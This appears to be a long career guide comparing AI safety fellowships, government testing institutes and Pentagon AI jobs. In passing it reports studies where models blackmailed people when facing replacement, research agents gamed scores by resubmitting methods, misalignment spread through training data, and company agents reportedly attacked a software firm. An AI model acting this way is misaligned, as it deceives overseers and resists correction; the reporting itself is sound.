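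### The non-military alternatives

Someone who can't get an AI safety job usually has civilian options other than unemployment, so a military job is worth taking only if it is better than the best of them.

For many career changers, that option is to stay in their profession and specialise in AI. A hospital lawyer could become the person who decides what the hospital demands from suppliers of diagnostic AI. She already has the job and her colleagues' trust, and she can test her interest without giving up her salary. *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort* (Smith, 2026) advertises a 12-week, part-time, remote program in which experienced professionals apply their expertise to catastrophic risks from AI. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* describes another part-time remote program, which offers mentoring and grants of up to $100,000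 to people pursuing AI policy jobs. Its second cohort had 45 participants, and the program had approved 15 grants. But if the lawyer stays at the hospital, it may never give her any important AI work.

Ordinary security engineering is an especially strong alternative. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and few programs train people for AI security. An engineer who learns to protect a bank's network can later use many of the same skills to protect a model's weights. A military security job might teach her as much, but clearance and secrecy would be drawbacks. AI tools are getting better at cybersecurity, so the demand for particular skills could change quickly.

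Machine-learning engineering provides useful experience too, though the choice of employer matters more. Improving a shop's product recommendations has little effect on AI safety, but making frontier models more capable may speed up the developments that safety researchers worry about. In both cases another engineer would probably do much of the work anyway, so the main benefit is what the person learns.

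A PhD suits people who want to do deep research and already have a supervisor interested in safety. A five-year PhD starting in autumn 2027 would end in 2032. In 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant*, Benjamin Todd considers scenarios ranging from human-level AI by 2029 to decades of little progress, and explains why not everyone should bet on the fastest one. On the fastest timeline, a student would need to do useful research during the PhD, because the jobs she was training for might have changed completely by the end. If progress is slow, five years of training would be much less risky. Students can leave early, but they would have given up several years of a higher salary.

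Support jobs in AI safety are closer to what most generalists want, and some pay well. IAPS's *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate* (2026) advertised two to five positions at $86,000 to $165,000, depending on seniority. Finance and legal jobs are often more open to outsiders than program management, which usually requires knowledge of the field. An accountant should therefore try for these jobs before ruling out AI safety.

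People can donate from almost any paid job. The review of hiring needs cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. These grantmakers often leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them, so giving the same grantmakers more money may achieve little at first. GovAI (2026) also says that more funding is available for ambitious projects than ever before. A donor can probably do more with a small project that she understands well, particularly one that the largest funder can't support. But someone in a military job can donate too, so donating is a reason to prefer the civilian job only if that job leaves her with more money to give.

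## Safety jobs inside AI companies: the Anthropic Fellows Program

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays engineers and researchers to spend four months on safety research with a mentor from the company. It is one of the most direct ways for a beginner to reach a frontier AI company's safety team. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that this and similar programs had recently led to most of its Alignment Science team's papers and new hires.

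The program began in December 2024 as a six-month scheme for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. More than 200 fellows have taken part. Fellows in the United States receive $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 over four months, and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend is far higher than MATS's, although MATS also covers housing and meals.

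Applicants need to be fluent in Python, available full-time for four months, and permitted to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. Anthropic would not sponsor visas for its 2026 fellows, so some people whom MATS would consider can't apply. Applicants don't need a PhD, a published paper or experience in machine learning. Selection starts with a written application and a reference check, followed by technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research.

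Mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with them. In one project, fellows put 16 frontier models into simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive files. When a model faced replacement or a conflict with its goals, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Another group studied "subliminal learning." They had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on the numbers, and the second model developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour also passed from one model to another this way, even after the researchers had rigorously filtered the data. The effect occurred only when both models came from the same base model.

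Some projects are closer to ordinary security work. Fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in blockchain contracts, along with two previously unknown software flaws. An earlier fellow developed a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from only a handful of examples. That method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

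Anthropic says over 65% of fellows have published work from the program. An older advertisement put the share who produced papers at over 80%, but that figure covered a single cohort, and a finished paper can take months to be published.

### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic's hiring figures look inconsistent because some count job offers and others count fellows who took jobs. Anthropic reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. In its January 2026 advertisement, it said over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. In April, it put that share at 25% to 50%. Its latest announcement puts the share of fellows from past cohorts who joined Anthropic to work full time on safety at over 35%.

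These figures can all be true. Everyone who joined had an offer, so the offer rate across the cohorts in the latest figure must be at least 35%, even if one cohort had a much lower rate. For example, if 10 of 40 fellows in one cohort received offers (25%) and 27 of 60 in another did (45%), the combined offer rate would be 37%. If 35 of those 37 accepted, 35% of all fellows would have joined. The 35% figure is the most useful for an applicant because it covers the most people and counts actual jobs.

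That figure applies only to people who get into the program. Anthropic's announcements and advertisements don't give the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate the fellowship's offer rate. If it were 5.7%, as at MATS, about one applicant in 50 would get a job at Anthropic.

Anthropic uses the fellowship partly to try out possible employees, so the fellowship probably improves a fellow's chances of being hired there more than an outside program would. But Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, and a fellow who turns down other work should plan for the likely case that she won't get an offer.

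### Programs that look similar

Not every Anthropic fellow works on safety. In January 2026 the company described the program's purpose as accelerating AI safety research, but by April it described the purpose as fostering "AI research and engineering talent." The program now has five tracks, listed in USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Two of them, on reinforcement learning and on the performance of machine-learning systems, could easily involve making models more capable. Anthropic considers applicants for every track by default, so anyone who would accept only a safety project should say so in the application.

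A separate fellowship has even less to do with safety. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertises four months of work for philosophers, lawyers, economists and other experts, who will evaluate and improve Claude's abilities in their fields. It pays $100,000 to $167,000, which is 1.5 to 2.5 times what a safety fellow earns. A parallel program takes scientists, and the data its first fellows built is now used in Claude's training, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. A philosopher who wants to reduce the risks from AI could take such a job for the contacts and savings, but she would be helping to improve Anthropic's product.

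The Anthropic Residency is for more senior people, such as professors, company founders and experienced engineers who want to move into AI. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so a six-week resident would earn about $40,000 to $58,000. Applications for the current round close on 22 November 2026. Residents don't need a background in machine learning, and they get time to study it. The residency would suit some of the experienced professionals whom other safety employers reject for lacking context, but only if they have a strong technical record.

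OpenAI has its own Safety Fellowship, a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited outside researchers to work on subjects such as safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and each must produce a paper, dataset or something similar. They can use OpenAI's models through the same kind of interface as paying customers, but they have no access to its internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*.

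Fellows have little say in what a company releases. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, notes that people in safety fellowships usually only advise, and that OpenAI hadn't explained how it would use their findings. A permanent employee may have more influence, which is one reason to want a staff job.

### The dispute over working for these companies

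The main argument for taking a safety job at a frontier company is that the company will build powerful AI whether or not a particular researcher joins. If so, it's better to have people inside who can find and fix dangerous behaviour. Some of this work is very hard to do from outside. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. An ordinary safety employee still probably sees much that the assessors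 don't.

Critics reply that safety staff also make the company look trustworthy. A regulator may worry less about a company that employs well-known safety researchers, and a talented engineer may feel more comfortable joining it, even if the researchers rarely change a decision. Olson's count of safety staff, only about 3% of the total, gives this argument some support. OpenAI's fellowship also attracted suspicion because, as The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* points out, OpenAI announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because a five-month program with a partner organisation was probably planned before the report appeared.

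Anthropic's record is also disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its decision to drop a commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, such as delaying a model and supporting a California safety law. Both men cited real decisions, so someone considering a job there has to judge which kind is more typical and whether the safety staff contributed to the good ones.

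Safety staff can also withdraw the credibility they lend a company. When an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about where the technology was heading, lawmakers paid attention. A stranger giving the same warning would probably have had a much smaller audience. But an employee who criticises the company without resigning may be fired. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff that autumn, two of whom had helped investigate an attack by the company's AI agents on the software firm Hugging Face. The three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The former employees also warned that the dismissals had already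 made their colleagues more afraid to speak.

The second objection is that safety work speeds up AI development. A company can sell a model more widely if the model follows instructions and doesn't help criminals, and the money pays for the next model. The fellow who found a faster way to block jailbreaks made Anthropic's models safer, but may also have helped the company release them sooner.

How much safety work speeds up a model's release depends on what the company would do without that work. If the company would hold the model back until the safeguards were ready, better safeguards bring the release forward. If it would release the model anyway, the researcher mostly just makes the model safer. This is awkward for defenders of company jobs, because the objection about speed is weaker for companies that are less willing to wait, but those companies also deserve less of the credibility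 that good researchers bring.

The dispute has also reached the 80,000 Hours job board, which many people use to find work in the field. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, urged 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs. He argued that OpenAI had broken a promise to its safety researchers and had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly in safety and information security. Barnes thought these jobs could do good even at a reckless company, since the world is better off if nobody steals its models. The demand to drop OpenAI's listings returned in 2026 over the company's military contract.

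Barnes's example is convincing for security jobs, where the benefit doesn't depend on persuading management. It is less convincing for someone whose job is to recommend delaying a release, because the company can ignore her. A listing probably does influence some readers, even with a disclaimer, because they trust 80,000 Hours to have filtered out bad jobs. But Arnold's demand would also have a downside. The people most likely to stop applying are those who take advice about AI risk seriously, and OpenAI would fill many of the jobs with people who worry less about it.

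The objections are weaker for a four-month fellowship than for a permanent job. Fellows mostly use public models and tools, and they aim to publish, so researchers elsewhere can use the results. A fellow who comes to distrust the company can finish her paper and leave before she has built her whole career there. She may still need a reference from her mentor, which makes it harder to criticise the company while she looks for another job.

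### Whether AI is replacing junior researchers

Frontier companies are also trying to automate the kind of research that fellows do. One of the clearest tests came from the Fellows Program itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known problems to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and checked the model's score before trying again.

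On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them shows no improvement. An agent therefore couldn't do well by fixing one kind of deception and ignoring the others. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

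For comparison, they paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose their own methods. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in the field and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. A single human idea could cost up to $1,200, compared with around $130 to run five agents for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models.

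The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans each submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from every failure and keep the best of roughly 150 attempts. Some of those attempts would have scored well partly by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero, so the human results there were easy to beat. The experiment shows that agents are good at searching for methods when a computer can score the results, but it didn't test how well the humans would have done with 48 hours, the same computers and a chance to revise their ideas.

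Chen and colleagues also gave agents human ideas to start from, but the agents did no better than when they chose their own direction. This result is harder to dismiss than the contest's because there were 30 runs of each kind. But someone still had to choose the problems, build the tests and watch for cheating, which the monitoring found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

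In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on work that no computer could score. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human teams had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, again built from Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 per question to spend on running the model, with more for experiments. A member of each human team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

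Both reviewers rejected the agents' work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers were impressed by their reading of the literature. But the agents judged their own progress badly. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats to their claims instead of rethinking the experiments, and they finished with more than half of their budgets for running the model unspent. Repeating one project with an OpenAI model led to much the same problems.

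The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than outside reviewers. Two papers are also a very small sample. Still, the scores were low enough that a slightly more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected both papers too.

The two studies are consistent because the agents in the first could check each idea against a score, while those in the second had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer. Much of alignment research is closer to the second. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, leading developers to trust a system they had failed to align. If that's right, safety teams will need people who can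 judge research even when agents run most of the experiments.

Neither experiment measured hiring or compared agents with beginners. Chen's human researchers had all worked in the field for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten problems. Kirgis's agents had to match teams that had spent months on their papers, and a new fellow given six days would very likely have failed too. A manager who read both studies might hire fewer juniors because agents can run the experiments, or more because the agents would produce far more results than her senior staff can check.

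Anthropic's recruitment is consistent with either response. The company still takes fellows who have never worked in machine learning, but its advertisement for the Residency says that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters. Beginners usually learn those skills by running experiments for someone more experienced, which is work the agents already do well. A fellow who can choose her project would therefore be wise to pick one where she has to design the test herself and defend it to her mentor. This advice could soon be out of date, since Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with newer models.

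## Government safety work: the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI

Researchers can test frontier models for a government instead of joining the companies that make them. The two best-known employers, both civilian, are the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, which changed its name to CAISSI in autumn 2026. AISI hires technical staff from almost any country, while CAISSI takes only US citizens and wasn't hiring for any of its teams at the end of September.

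### What AISI's staff do

AISI grew out of a government taskforce and launched in 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is part of Britain's science and technology department. Its staff study what advanced models can do, often before their public release, and develop ways to reduce the risks.

In one 2026 evaluation, staff at the AI Security Institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them. They found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

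The gap between closed and open models matters because a company can block a criminal who misuses its closed model, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. If a closed model released in January could carry out a new kind of attack, a bank might have until sometime between May and August to prepare before attackers had a similar tool that no company controlled. This estimate is rough because the next open model could arrive sooner and test tasks are usually simpler than real networks.

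Other staff study how people interact with AI. One team published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Another built RealityTest, a benchmark in five languages that checks whether a model discloses that it is an AI when asked.

### Getting a job at AISI

In June 2026, the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, strategy and operations. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes how it hires. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews. Applicants for other jobs have the same number of interviews and sometimes a presentation or take-home task. Software may summarise and help prioritise applications, but people make every decision, according to the institute's *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous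 Systems Team*.

AISI can also fill some jobs without the fair and open competition that British law normally requires for government posts. In 2024, it told the regulator that the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The regulator let it make a small number of these appointments under set conditions, and raised the limit as AISI showed it was meeting them, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). This helps applicants AISI already knows about, but it probably means that some jobs never go through an open round. The exceptions are for bringing in skills for a fixed period, so anyone who gets an offer should ask how long the job will last.

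For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost all nationalities and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs need Commonwealth citizenship, a right to settle in Britain or something similar. Some jobs also require a security clearance. The two lower clearance levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A Brazilian engineer in São Paulo could therefore get a visa for a technical job that needs no clearance, but would probably have to live in Britain for two years before taking one that does.

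The careers page doesn't give salaries, but a 2025 advertisement for a research scientist, preserved on IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered £125,000 to £135,000 at one level and £145,000 at the next. The base salary was £68,770 at both levels, and a "technical talent allowance" made up the rest. The allowance is ordinary pay, but AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. The contribution would therefore be about £19,900 a year, compared with £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

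AISI's careers page doesn't give applicant numbers either, so outsiders can't calculate an offer rate. In late November 2026, the page listed only one job, for a workplace technology engineer to work on AISI's internal systems, and none for safety researchers.

### CAISI's changes of name, remit and leadership

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it in 2025, a change that FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as "pivoting away from 'safety.'" The administration's AI Action Plan then gave it 17 assignments, including security research, voluntary standards, national security evaluations and analysis of foreign competition.

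CAISI kept testing for dangerous abilities after its name changed, and much of this work would count as safety work whatever the agency was called. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

In an executive order on 29 September 2026, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came from that order. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com report about NASA, points out that the order kept the government's existing definition of AI, so the new name isn't evidence that CAISI now studies more advanced systems than before.

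CAISI's hiring has changed much more. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, invited experts to join as federal employees or guest researchers. NIST then advertised jobs under a power that lets it hire directly when an occupation has a "severe shortage of candidates." One February 2026 advertisement, reposted by Fresh Gov Jobs, counted volunteer work as experience and said NIST would read only the first two pages of a résumé.

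By 30 September 2026, however, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. The teams cover the security of AI agents, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, general assessment of frontier models, the use of AI in workplaces, and partnerships. The workplace team still takes part in a national research associateship program with application rounds in February and August, which may be the best remaining route into the centre. Employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

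NIST's careers page doesn't list the centre's staff numbers, but its budget of $10 million a year limits them. If each employee cost $250,000 in salary, benefits and office space, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million.

The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the administration removed Collin Burns after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The director of NIST has run the centre since then, in addition to his own job. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) mentions other departures but doesn't give a number.

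The White House has taken more control this autumn. It planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to work under its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. By November, Cairncross was leaving. His successor was previously the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

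Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. CAISSI has announced no jobs as a result of either step. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may press for more testing, since they have complained that the administration defers too much to technology companies. An applicant who needs a salary by spring can't rely on these possibilities leading to jobs in time.

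### How the two jobs compare

Both governments pay much less than the companies whose models they test. AISI's £145,000 is worth about $190,000, while the Anthropic safety job described earlier starts at $350,000. Even an Anthropic fellow, who may be new to the field, earns at about the same rate as the senior research scientist at AISI. In the United States, most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, so CAISI probably can't offer much more. AISI still pays far more than a training fellowship such as MATS, and most people could live comfortably on its salary in London.

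Jobs at AISI look safer from political change than jobs at CAISI, though not completely safe. AISI survived a change of governing party in 2024 and of prime minister in July 2026. It has replaced many of its leaders this year, but there's no sign that ministers forced them out over their previous employers. CAISI's director, by contrast, lost his job because of his past employer. A junior tester is a less obvious target than a director, but she could still lose her manager, project or team's budget.

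The two also differ in how much staff can publish. AISI offers its researchers opportunities to publish, and in June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its evaluations, according to its own announcement. CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This research is useful, but staff at the centre can't count on having such a partner for their own projects.

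Neither body can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and AISI's access now depends partly on the US government. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US officials had tested them. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without letting anyone outside the United States test it first, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI did get early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and in October a minister said it was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume its access is permanent, as reported in Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

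AISI seems to influence the UK government. On 29 November 2026, it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee the next day (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). He had the letter published, announced a cabinet committee on AI, and gave AISI the task of proposing international standards (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham may have wanted to act on AI anyway, but he relied on AISI's assessment when he explained why, and few nonprofit researchers could expect a prime minister to repeat their conclusions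 within a day.

The US government has stronger powers but doesn't necessarily use them on the centre's advice. In June, the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models. Fall, then CAISI's director, took part in talks about restoring access, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. His role shows that the centre was close to an important decision, but not that its tests led to the order. A tester there might never learn whether her findings had mattered.

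### How far the work serves national security

AISI, which replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, has close ties to the security services. Its interim director in June 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its advisory board includes national security specialists, and the research scientist hired through the 2025 advertisement had to be willing to undergo the highest level of vetting.

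The American centre's ties to national security agencies are more explicit. Its agreements with companies allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. Companies often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. According to NIST's advertisement for the cyber team, staff would evaluate models' "cyber offense capabilities" and work closely with the national security community. Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* explains that a related NIST consortium works with the intelligence agencies' research arm on faults in language models, partly so that analysts can use the models.

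These are civilian jobs, unlike the Pentagon jobs in the next section, but the results of a dangerous-capability test can help attackers as well as defenders. To find out whether a model can break into a computer system, a tester might switch off the model's safeguards, connect it to hacking tools, try different instructions until it performs as well as it can, and record what it managed to break. A company can use the tester's report to repair the weakness, but a military hacking unit could also use it to choose a model and the best way to instruct that model. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has happened, because classified work leaves little public record.

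The case for testing is that attackers are already using AI. Burnham told the parliamentary committee that AI had assisted an attack that forced Britain's benefits ministry to take services offline, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Without testing, a government might not learn about a new ability until someone had used it in an attack. Intelligence agencies can test models themselves, so a tester who refuses a job at AISI probably doesn't deprive them of much, but hospitals and banks may miss a warning that nobody else would have given them.

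That argument depends on the warning reaching hospitals and banks, and critics of the US government doubt that it will. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. If only security agencies read a test report, they can use its findings for attacks, but the public gets little help defending against them. The case for testing is therefore much stronger at AISI, which still publishes, than at CAISI while its reports stay private.

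Government testers have no customers to lose, whereas the outside firms that AI companies hire to evaluate their models may hesitate to offend a company that can restrict or end their access. Government testers' access is voluntary too, however, and critics also question how much they add to this private testing. Their work is probably hardest to replace when it draws on classified knowledge, such as a weapons expert's knowledge of which step in making a toxin is difficult, but that is also the work they would be least able to describe to a later employer.

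Before joining, an applicant who morally objects to offensive work should ask who receives the test results, whether she can publish, and whether she can turn down a classified project. AISI advertises the freedom to pursue research bets without pressure to sell a product, but that doesn't mean staff can refuse assignments.

### Moving between government and safety organisations

Several people have moved from frontier companies to government safety work. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist, a post he has since left. Burns went from Anthropic to CAISI but was there for only four days, which suggests that the same move is risky while the US government is in conflict with Anthropic.

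People have also moved in the other direction. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. The former Foreign Office and Singaporean civil servants mentioned earlier also found places at safety organisations, though neither came from a government AI institute. Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

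Most of these people were senior, and well-known people get offers that a junior tester wouldn't. For a junior, it matters more that AISI staff can publish and get references that safety employers rely on. A junior at CAISI might do equally good work but would have more trouble proving it if her reports stayed unpublished and safety employers didn't know most of her colleagues.

Readers who are neither British nor American can still apply for AISI's technical jobs, and their nationality is an obstacle only if the job requires a clearance. EU citizens can also try the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from a company, evaluate its model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever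 is higher. A tester there could therefore help to build a case that a company can't simply ignore. The Commission normally hires only EU citizens, often on fixed-term contracts, and its recruitment can be slow. An Indian or Nigerian engineer would probably do better to apply to AISI.

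## Military AI jobs in practice: hiring at the Pentagon

The Pentagon is recruiting AI engineers after losing about a tenth of its civilian workforce. Its civilian staff fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, a loss that included some 7,600 IT workers. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers*, takes these figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO also found that the Pentagon hadn't consistently analysed the effects of its cuts, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: DOD Cut Civilian Workforce Without Consistent Impact Analysis*. The vacancies are real, but the Pentagon has recently shown that it can cut staff quickly.

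### The jobs on offer

The main way in for a civilian engineer is the US Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025 to bring mostly early-career technologists into government for two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) assesses applicants and gives agencies a shared list of those who qualify, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). At launch, the program offered about 1,000 places at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year and required no degree, according to TechRadar's *The White House wants to poach tech giants' best workers*.

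Hiring has been slower than planned. By mid-April 2026, OPM had sent agencies 717 names: 353 software engineers, 201 data scientists and a mixed group of 163 (FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*). A month later, agencies had hired about 200 people, but only about 10 had started work (FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*). The number at work reached about 60 in June and about 500 in mid-November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Passing OPM's tests therefore does not guarantee a job. The May hires equaled 28% of the names on the April lists, although agencies were still choosing.

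These totals cover the whole government, and the Pentagon's share may have been small at first. The Treasury's chief information officer said in April that he had recruited over 100 people from the program. If all of them were among the 200 hired by May, about 100 were left for the Pentagon and all other agencies combined.

In summer 2026, OPM and the Pentagon started War Force, a campaign within the Tech Force to fill jobs at the Pentagon. It recruits "forward deployed engineers," who work alongside the people using their software, including in individual military units. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes the aim as "a more lethal United States military" and mentions attracting hundreds of applicants. DefenseScoop's *Trump administration announces ‘War Force’ effort* reported this as a plan to hire hundreds. The difference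 affects an applicant's chances, since a few hundred applicants might produce only a few dozen hires.

The Pentagon's AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), has been recruiting through the same campaign. The only vacancy on its *Build with us* page is the War Force job. The office says there that it wants people who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks," so someone with a background in AI governance would probably do better elsewhere.

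CDAO has also been an unstable place to work. In spring 2025 it lost several senior leaders, as well as the director of its digital service and her team (DefenseScoop, *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*). According to later budget documents, the office's chief technology officer directorate "no longer exists or manages resources." CDAO's next permanent head, Douglas Matty, took over in April 2025 and was leaving by December (DefenseScoop, 2025).

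In August 2025, the Pentagon also moved CDAO, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under its research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, then CDAO's acting principal deputy, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office work much faster. He may be right, but he was defending his own organisation. A new engineer there can expect her manager and priorities to change during a two-year appointment.

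People can also work on military AI for a contractor. Booz Allen Hamilton, for example, won a five-year, $674 million contract to expand and maintain one of the Pentagon's data platforms. Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI, which all sell to the armed forces, are among the 37 partner companies of the Tech Force. A contractor may be able to move an unhappy engineer to a civilian project, which a military unit can't do. But the Pentagon can end a contractor's work at very short notice.

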